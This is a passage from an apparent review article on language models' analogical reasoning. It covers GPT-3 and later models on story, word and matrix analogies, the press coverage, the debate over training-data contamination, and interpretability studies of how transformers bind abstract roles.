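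The last column reports a test for a flaw in the stories. In many of them, only the correct target follows the source sentence by sentence. One source begins with a mule who finds some pears, suspects they are rotten and decides to get some to find out. The correct target begins with a girl who finds some records, suspects they are bad and decides to buy them to find out. A solver could pick it by matching sentences, without thinking about causes. Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct targets to remove this resemblance, and both GPT-4 and people did worse. GPT-4's score fell more than people's, but it lost only five answers out of 36 and was still level with them. Lewis and Mitchell say that 18 stories are too few to give useful statistics on the size of these effects.

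*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of the flaw. The researchers used BERT, a much older and smaller language model, to turn each story into a list of numbers, then picked the target whose numbers were closest to the source's. This method got 14 of the 18 far analogies right (78%), while GPT-3 got 24 of 36 (67%). Right and wrong targets differed only slightly in how close they were to the source, and the stories that BERT separated easily were not the ones people found easy. Still, a score in the seventies on this set is weak evidence that a solver has understood the causes.

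Inani and colleagues also gave the stories to newer models 100 times each, with the order balanced. GPT-4o scored 82%, and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models scored 85%, the same as the UCLA students. When each model first wrote itself hints, the scores rose to 89% and 92%. The one sample hint they print argues for the correct story, so writing hints is probably much like letting the model reason in writing before it answers. The models' accuracy mostly did not correlate with how hard people found each story. By then the stories had been in circulation for three decades, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen them in training.

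### Bigger sets of stories

Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023), in *ARN*, built a test that is large enough to settle more. It has 1,096 problems made from short stories that illustrate proverbs, and two stories count as analogous if the same proverb fits both. One such pair has an entrepreneur who says that early hardships made her better, and a young presenter in a village whom repeated setbacks make stronger. The wrong option can be either unlike the source or deceptively like it on the surface. These are the scores for the best-known model and for two research assistants, who did 120 of the problems:

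| Correct story | Wrong story | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Unlike the source | 94% | 99% |
| Near | Like the source | 93% | 97% |
| Far | Unlike the source | 57% | 97% |
| Far | Like the source | 29% | 91% |

In the last row, GPT-4 chose the story with the matching surface about seven times in ten, whereas guessing would pick it half the time. GPT-4 did much better on Gentner's far analogies, and the difference in materials probably explains a good part of the gap. In Gentner's far problems both targets have the same characters, so surface resemblance to the source gives little reason to prefer the wrong one. Sourati and colleagues set surface similarity against analogy, and for each source they picked the far analogy that a language model rated least similar to it. They also defined analogy by a shared moral, which is looser than a shared chain of causes. ChatGPT also did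 poorly on a second large set, *StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), where it scored around 30% on the multiple-choice questions and people scored over 85%.

*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that part of the difficulty lay in getting from the details of a story to its gist. In this later study, a language model split each story into events and relabeled them in general terms, so that "Johnny had too many projects" became a "struggle". A separate program then matched the labels across stories. The general labels consistently improved the results, and the combined system matched or outperformed language models that judged the stories directly.

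Tests of recent models are scarce. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, wrote that they knew of no systematic assessment of systems such as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor. The closest study is *When Models Know More Than They Say* by McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), who reused the proverb stories. They found the three-story format "trivially solvable" in preliminary trials, so they gave models the harder task of scoring 20 candidate stories for how well each paralleled a source story. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored a candidate that shared the source's proverb above one that did not about 89% of the time. Two small Llama models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

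The best models now seem much better at far analogies than GPT-3 and GPT-4 were. In 2023, GPT-4 did worse than guessing on the hardest of these problems. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because McGovern and colleagues mixed near and far analogies in each set of candidates and did not test people. The stories had also been public for more than two years, so the models may have seen them in training.

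### From one problem to another

In all these tests, the solver only has to recognise or complete an analogy. People also use analogies to solve problems, and Webb and colleagues tested GPT-3 on this with a method that Holyoak had helped to invent. They printed GPT-3's answers in full but did not score them. Each result comes from a single conversation, so the results are examples and don't give a success rate.

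In the main problem, a doctor has a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weak rays would harm neither. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Few people think of this without help. In 1980 Mary Gick and Holyoak first gave people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time.

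GPT-3's answers depended on what came before the problem:

- With the tumour problem alone, it suggested placing a radioactive source in or near the tumour. This is a real treatment, but not the intended solution.
- After the general's story, it gave the intended solution. When asked, it also matched the general to the doctor, the army to the rays and the dictator in the fortress to the tumour.
- With two irrelevant stories added, one about wine merchants and one about twins who cheat in a race, it went back to the radioactive source.
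- With the same three stories and a remark that one of them might contain a hint, it picked out the general's story and gave the intended solution.

People show the same pattern. As *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) recounts, few of Gick and Holyoak's participants used the general's story spontaneously. When the researchers told participants to treat it as a hint, all of them solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% found at least part of the solution in another.

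The tumour problem is famous, and GPT-3 could name the year and journal of the 1980 study. But GPT-3 didn't give the solution without the story, as it should have if it had simply memorised it. It could still have learned the story and solution as a pair, so Webb and colleagues also tried lesser-known stories about a researcher who repairs a sealed lightbulb with several weak lasers or ultrasound beams. GPT-3 solved the tumour problem with these stories too. This is decent evidence that it was using the story it was given, at least when the solution carries over almost word for word.

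The other problem comes from a study of children. The solver sits at a table and has to move gumballs from a nearby bowl to one out of reach, using items such as a walking cane, a large sheet of heavy paper, a cardboard tube and string. Children who first heard a story in which a genie uses a magic staff to pull a distant bottle closer tended to use the cane to pull the far bowl closer. Given the same story, GPT-3 proposed a contraption of cut tubes and paper rope that would not work. It could still match the gumballs to the genie's jewels and the bowls to his bottles.

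GPT-3 came closer with a version of the story in which the genie rolls his magic carpet into a tube and sends the jewels through it. It suggested rolling up the paper and pushing the gumballs through, which is essentially what children do after that story, but it added some unnecessary steps. Webb and colleagues attributed its failures to poor physical reasoning rather than trouble with the analogy. This is consistent with GPT-3's correct matches, though the children also had the advantage of handling the real objects.

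Webb and colleagues listed this lack of physical understanding among GPT-3's limits, along with its trouble with causal relations between stories from different domains. They also noted that it has no long-term memory for particular episodes. It could use the general's story while the story was in its prompt, but it returned to its original answer once they cleared the prompt. Every test in the study therefore supplied the source along with the target. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to think of a source themselves, and Gick and Holyoak's participants often failed to, even when they had just read one.

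## Press coverage and the argument over what the results mean

*Nature Human Behaviour* published the article on 31 July 2023, and UCLA announced it with a press release by Holly Ober titled *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*. The text of the release was more qualified than its headline. Ober gave scores only for the digit matrices, 80% for GPT-3 and just under 60% for the students, and reported that the students did better on the stories. She also quoted Webb's warning that "this system has major limitations". His example was using tools to solve a physical task, where GPT-3 gave "nonsensical" suggestions for problems that children can sometimes solve quickly.

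Holyoak told reporters that the team was "extremely surprised". The UCLA group had built its own computer model of human analogy. According to Holyoak, this model was still the best at analogy problems until December 2022, when Webb tried the latest upgrade of GPT-3, "and it was as good or better".

The headlines left out much of what was in the release. Government Technology ran a *San Francisco Chronicle* story under the headline *UCLA Tests Whether ChatGPT Is Smarter Than College Students*. ChatGPT did not produce the main results. In the paper, Webb and colleagues called it "distinct" from the model they tested, although OpenAI released the two at about the same time. The article named GPT-3 but applied the 80% figure to the whole set of tests. It also said the researchers had designed the tests so that the program would not have seen them before. That is true of the matrices, but the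 word pairs and stories came from earlier studies.

Other outlets led with the SAT, including Popular Science, whose headline was *GPT-3 is pretty good at taking the SATs*. In the study, GPT-3 answered only a set of old SAT analogy questions, not the whole exam. The release had probably added to the confusion by illustrating those questions with "love is to hate as rich is to which word?", a problem in a different format. Popular Science did add that a system good at taking tests is not generally intelligent the way a person is. IT Voice went furthest with *ChatGPT can easily gain admission to universities like Harvard and Yale*, which nothing in the study supports.

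Gizmodo called the claims "pretty outlandish" and asked how anyone could know what was missing from training data that OpenAI kept secret. The question was a good one, but it applied least to Raven's test, which Gizmodo was asking about, because the researchers had replaced Raven's figures with new digit problems. Later publicity could be just as sweeping in the other direction. The University of Amsterdam put the headline "Why GPT can't think like humans" on a study in which GPT-4 had outscored people on the unaltered matrices.

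The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at GPT-3 large language model* (2023) also gave journalists in Britain a comment from an outside expert, Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey. He called the paper "fascinating" and thought it added to hints of something unexpected in language models. He said emergent abilities could be one path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He urged caution about building bigger systems before researchers understand what is happening inside them. He discussed what would follow if the finding held up, but did not assess the tests.

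### Contamination and the meaning of "zero-shot"

A month later, in the *MIT Technology Review* article *Large language models aren't people*, Heaven (2023) asked what a high score on such a test means when a language model gets it, a question most of the coverage had not addressed. Webb told him that he had been "really shocked" when he tried abstract problems on GPT-3 in early 2022. He was used to building neural networks with particular reasoning abilities designed into them, and GPT-3 seemed to have picked up such abilities from predicting text.

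One reason for doubt is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test problems or close variants of them. Heaven's clearest example came from Horace He, a machine-learning engineer who gave GPT-4 problems from a programming contest website. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten from after 2021, roughly when its training data ended. Webb said that "we really can't conclude much of anything" from a model's success on the many academic and professional exams available online. He had written the matrices from scratch for this reason.

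Hodel and West used that remark against his own study. They argued that "zero-shot" implies that the model was not trained on the problems or variants of them, and that the paper failed to establish this for any of its four tasks. They cited the journal's published review file, where Webb and colleagues had conceded that GPT-3 might have been trained on other letter-string problems, since a number of web pages discuss them. Hodel and West accepted that outsiders can hardly ever prove that something is absent from a model's training data, but said that this difficulty does not excuse making the claim.

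Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "zero-shot". Webb and colleagues used it for solving a task without direct training on it, and GPT-3's results fit that definition. If the term also rules out earlier exposure to similar problems, almost no result from a commercial model could qualify, and the students' results might not either, since they had also seen puzzles before. A more useful question is how much earlier exposure could have raised GPT-3's score on each task.

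- **Digit matrices:** probably not by much. This is the only task for which Webb and colleagues wrote that they could "be sure" GPT-3 had never seen problems of the type.
- **Letter strings:** possibly a good deal. Asking GPT-3 what it knew about such puzzles was a weak check, because a model can benefit from text that it cannot describe.
- **Word pairs:** possibly, despite the clean check for memorised answers, since all four sets already existed. The researchers did believe that nobody had put the SAT questions online.
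- **Stories:** probably not by much. The materials were old, but if GPT-3 had memorised the answers, they did it little good.

Hodel and West also offered another explanation for the human-like pattern of errors. People may write fewer solutions to puzzles they find hard, and a model trained on what people write would then do worse on those puzzles without reasoning as people do. This could explain the errors on the letter strings, but it is less plausible for the matrices, which had no solutions online. GPT-3's errors did follow the students' more closely on the letter strings, as this explanation would predict, but the two tasks differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

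### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a model

Hodel and West also object that nobody has shown that tests like Raven's, which psychologists have checked on people, measure the same thing in a language model. Mitchell made the same point to Heaven about giving IQ tests to machines: "It doesn't mean the same thing that it means for a human." This objection would stand even if the training data were fully public.

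Heaven's article gives an example from another area, the ability to work out what someone else believes. GPT-3 read about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and correctly predicted that a person who reads the label and can't see inside will expect chocolate. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, then made the bag transparent. GPT-3 got variations like this one wrong when they required a few extra steps of reasoning. A person who passes one version will usually pass the other.

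Webb and colleagues noted that people who do well on one sort of analogy problem (verbal, spatial or mathematical) tend to do well on the others, and they took GPT-3's success on the matrices as evidence that it had the "core capabilities underlying analogy". This assumes that a correlation measured in people also holds for GPT-3, and their own results suggest that it doesn't carry over neatly. GPT-3 beat the average student on the matrices but was not reliably better than chance on far analogies between stories. Their better defence is that they tested several kinds of analogy directly, so the claim that GPT-3 could solve a range of them does not depend on the human correlation. But the claim that it reasons "about as well as a college student" would need a similar correlation to hold for GPT-3, because it also covers problems nobody tested.

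Comparisons with people can also understate a model's ability. Hodel and West imagined giving such a test to adults and children. The adults would probably score higher, but it would be absurd to conclude that children can't reason about new problems. By the same logic, a model that scores below people on an altered test may still have some of this ability.

Webb and colleagues based their reply to the critics on a related distinction between a core ability and the side demands of a particular test. For example, a person who knows the rules of chess but can't see the board will play badly. Webb and colleagues argued that the side demand in the shuffled-alphabet puzzles was counting. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers usually apply this distinction to models in one direction only, explaining away successes as shortcuts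 but treating failures as proof that the ability is missing. When psychologists test people, they accept that either a success or a failure can mislead.

That seems fair, but researchers have to identify and test a side demand, or they can use it to excuse any failure. Webb and colleagues identified counting as one such demand and tested it by letting GPT-4 run code. But counting does not explain why GPT-4 did worse when the blank was in a different position in the matrices, or why it favoured whichever story came first.

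### Do the models reason as people do?

A model could be good at analogies and still solve them in an unhuman way. Webb and colleagues left this open in 2023 but offered some conjectures. The size and variety of GPT-3's training data might have forced it to develop mechanisms like those behind human analogy. They also pointed to two features of the transformer, the type of neural network on which GPT-3 and most other language models are built:

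- **Similarity.** A transformer's central operation, attention, compares the items in its input with one another and scores how similar they are. Psychologists' models of analogy also use similarity to decide which parts of the source match which parts of the target.
- **Variable binding.** This means keeping a role, such as "the first item", separate from whatever fills it, so that the same rule can apply to new items. Attention uses one set of numbers to find a piece of information and another to carry its content, which is arguably a form of this.

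They also raised the opposite possibility, that GPT-3 might use its sheer scale to solve a hard problem all at once, whereas people break it into parts because their working capacity is small. However it worked, GPT-3 had not acquired the ability as people do. It had learned from far more language than any person hears, and that language was full of analogies made by people. Nothing suggested that such a system would start to think analogically without such language. In this sense, they wrote, its ability is "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence".

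Researchers could not tell from test scores alone which of these possibilities was right. In Ober's release, Webb asked for access to the workings of OpenAI's models, saying, "We're just doing inputs and getting outputs."

Inputs and outputs can still reveal differences if the test is designed to look for them. Musker and colleagues wrote problems that link words to symbols. In one, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, so the expected answer for "oval" is c c. They gave such problems to 194 people, mostly students at Brown University, and to several models. On the basic version, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model did not differ significantly from people.

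The differences appeared when the researchers changed how they presented the pairs. Listing the same pairs in a scrambled order did not clearly affect people's scores but lowered those of all three models. Replacing the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", lowered people's rate of expected answers by about 15 percentage points, GPT-4's by about 60 and Claude 3's by about 50. When the researchers removed the words altogether, GPT-4 gave the expected answer about 90% of the time and Claude 3 about 80%. The models could therefore complete the symbols, but they were worse than people at ignoring irrelevant words.

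In another set of problems, the symbols depended on the meanings of the words. An animal might get one symbol for each leg, with the type of symbol showing whether it is a mammal. Claude 3 matched people on every version. GPT-4 did badly when the number of symbols mattered, and it also failed a simpler check of producing the right number of characters. This supports Webb and colleagues' view that poor counting can hide an ability to see analogies.

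Musker and colleagues also found that GPT-3 did poorly, and suggested that earlier claims of human-level analogy "may have been premature". But they tested text-davinci-002, the predecessor of the model in the 2023 study, so their finding is only indirect evidence about the original result. They have stronger evidence that models and people process these problems differently, at least for models of that generation.

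### Looking inside

OpenAI kept the workings of GPT-3 private, so researchers had to study other models to see how they solve analogies. Webb helped lead some of this work. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with public weights. They gave it a much simpler task than the matrices. The prompt shows two sequences that follow a pattern, either ABA ("lamp fish lamp") or ABB ("lamp fish fish"), then the first two words of another sequence, and the model has to supply the last word. The words are random, so associations between them don't help. Llama got 95% right.

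The researchers concluded that it did this in three steps, each carried out by a different group of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text):

1. Early in the network, some heads convert each word into something like a variable, "A" or "B", according to which other words it matches.
2. In the middle, other heads use the pattern of variables in the examples to predict which variable comes next.
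3. Near the end, a third group looks up which word that variable stands for in the unfinished sequence.

To test this, they built pairs of prompts in which the same word ended an example but played the A role in one prompt and the B role in the other. When they copied the output of the relevant heads from one prompt into the other, the model's preference shifted toward the answer that fit the pattern of the prompt they had copied from. Since the word had not changed, the heads must have carried information about its role. Switching off the most important heads quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero, but they had to switch off nearly all of the unimportant heads to get the same result.

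This is good evidence against the view that language models only retrieve and recombine familiar text, and it is close to what Webb and colleagues had guessed about variable binding. But the variables were not perfectly abstract, because the heads' output still contained traces of the particular words. This might help explain why models, like people, do better with some content than with other content. The task also involves only one relation, sameness, which is very different from the causes and intentions in the story test.

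Other kinds of analogy may work differently inside a model. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on invented facts about two sets of items with the same relations among them, then asked them to match an item in one set to its counterpart in the other. The networks first memorised the facts, then learned to chain them together, and only later learned the analogy. This last step failed when there were too few kinds of relation, and widening the network helped only up to a point.

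When the network succeeded, it had arranged the two sets in matching positions in its internal space, so it could get from an item to its counterpart by adding a fixed list of numbers. This closely resembles the old "king minus man plus woman" method for word pairs. Minegishi and colleagues saw similar signs in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama, where the matching positions formed from layer to layer as the right answer became more probable. They acknowledged that most of this evidence is correlational.

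*The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) reports a comparable pattern for stories. In the models' middle layers, analogous stories became easier to separate from others. When a model answered correctly, its internal representations of the source and target stories were more closely aligned, even though the stories shared few words. This would be expected if the models were matching the stories part by part, as theories of human analogy propose that people do, but it does not show that the matching produced the right answers.

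The most direct test of the 2023 conjectures came in November 2026. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. To test whether a network used abstract roles, they swapped its internal signal for "A" with its signal for "B" and counted how often it then gave the other pattern's answer, which they called the flip rate. When the networks first became accurate, the flip rate was 0% for those trained with 50 different tokens and close to 100% for those trained with 500 or more. Networks trained with few different tokens started with a statistical shortcut and developed abstract roles only after much longer training, if at all.

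The transformer's features mattered much less. When Li and Webb removed the separation between finding information and carrying it, the flip rate was still 100%. Replacing the built-in similarity calculation left it at about 90%. Even a plain network with no attention reached 100%, though it took about twice as long to train. The guess about varied training data has held up well, but the two transformer features were unnecessary, at least on this small task. The networks reproduced only the first of the three steps found in Llama and used a different method to apply the pattern.

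Li and Webb trained some networks on data in which every token always played the same role, so a network could succeed by learning which tokens were A's and which were B's. These networks scored almost perfectly on ordinary test problems, but their flip rate was near zero. When the researchers reversed the tokens' roles, the networks trained with only 100 tokens failed. A near-perfect test score can therefore come from a shortcut. Hodel and West, and Lewis and Mitchell, changed the surface of the problems, which is a sound way to look for such shortcuts provided that the change doesn't add a new difficulty.
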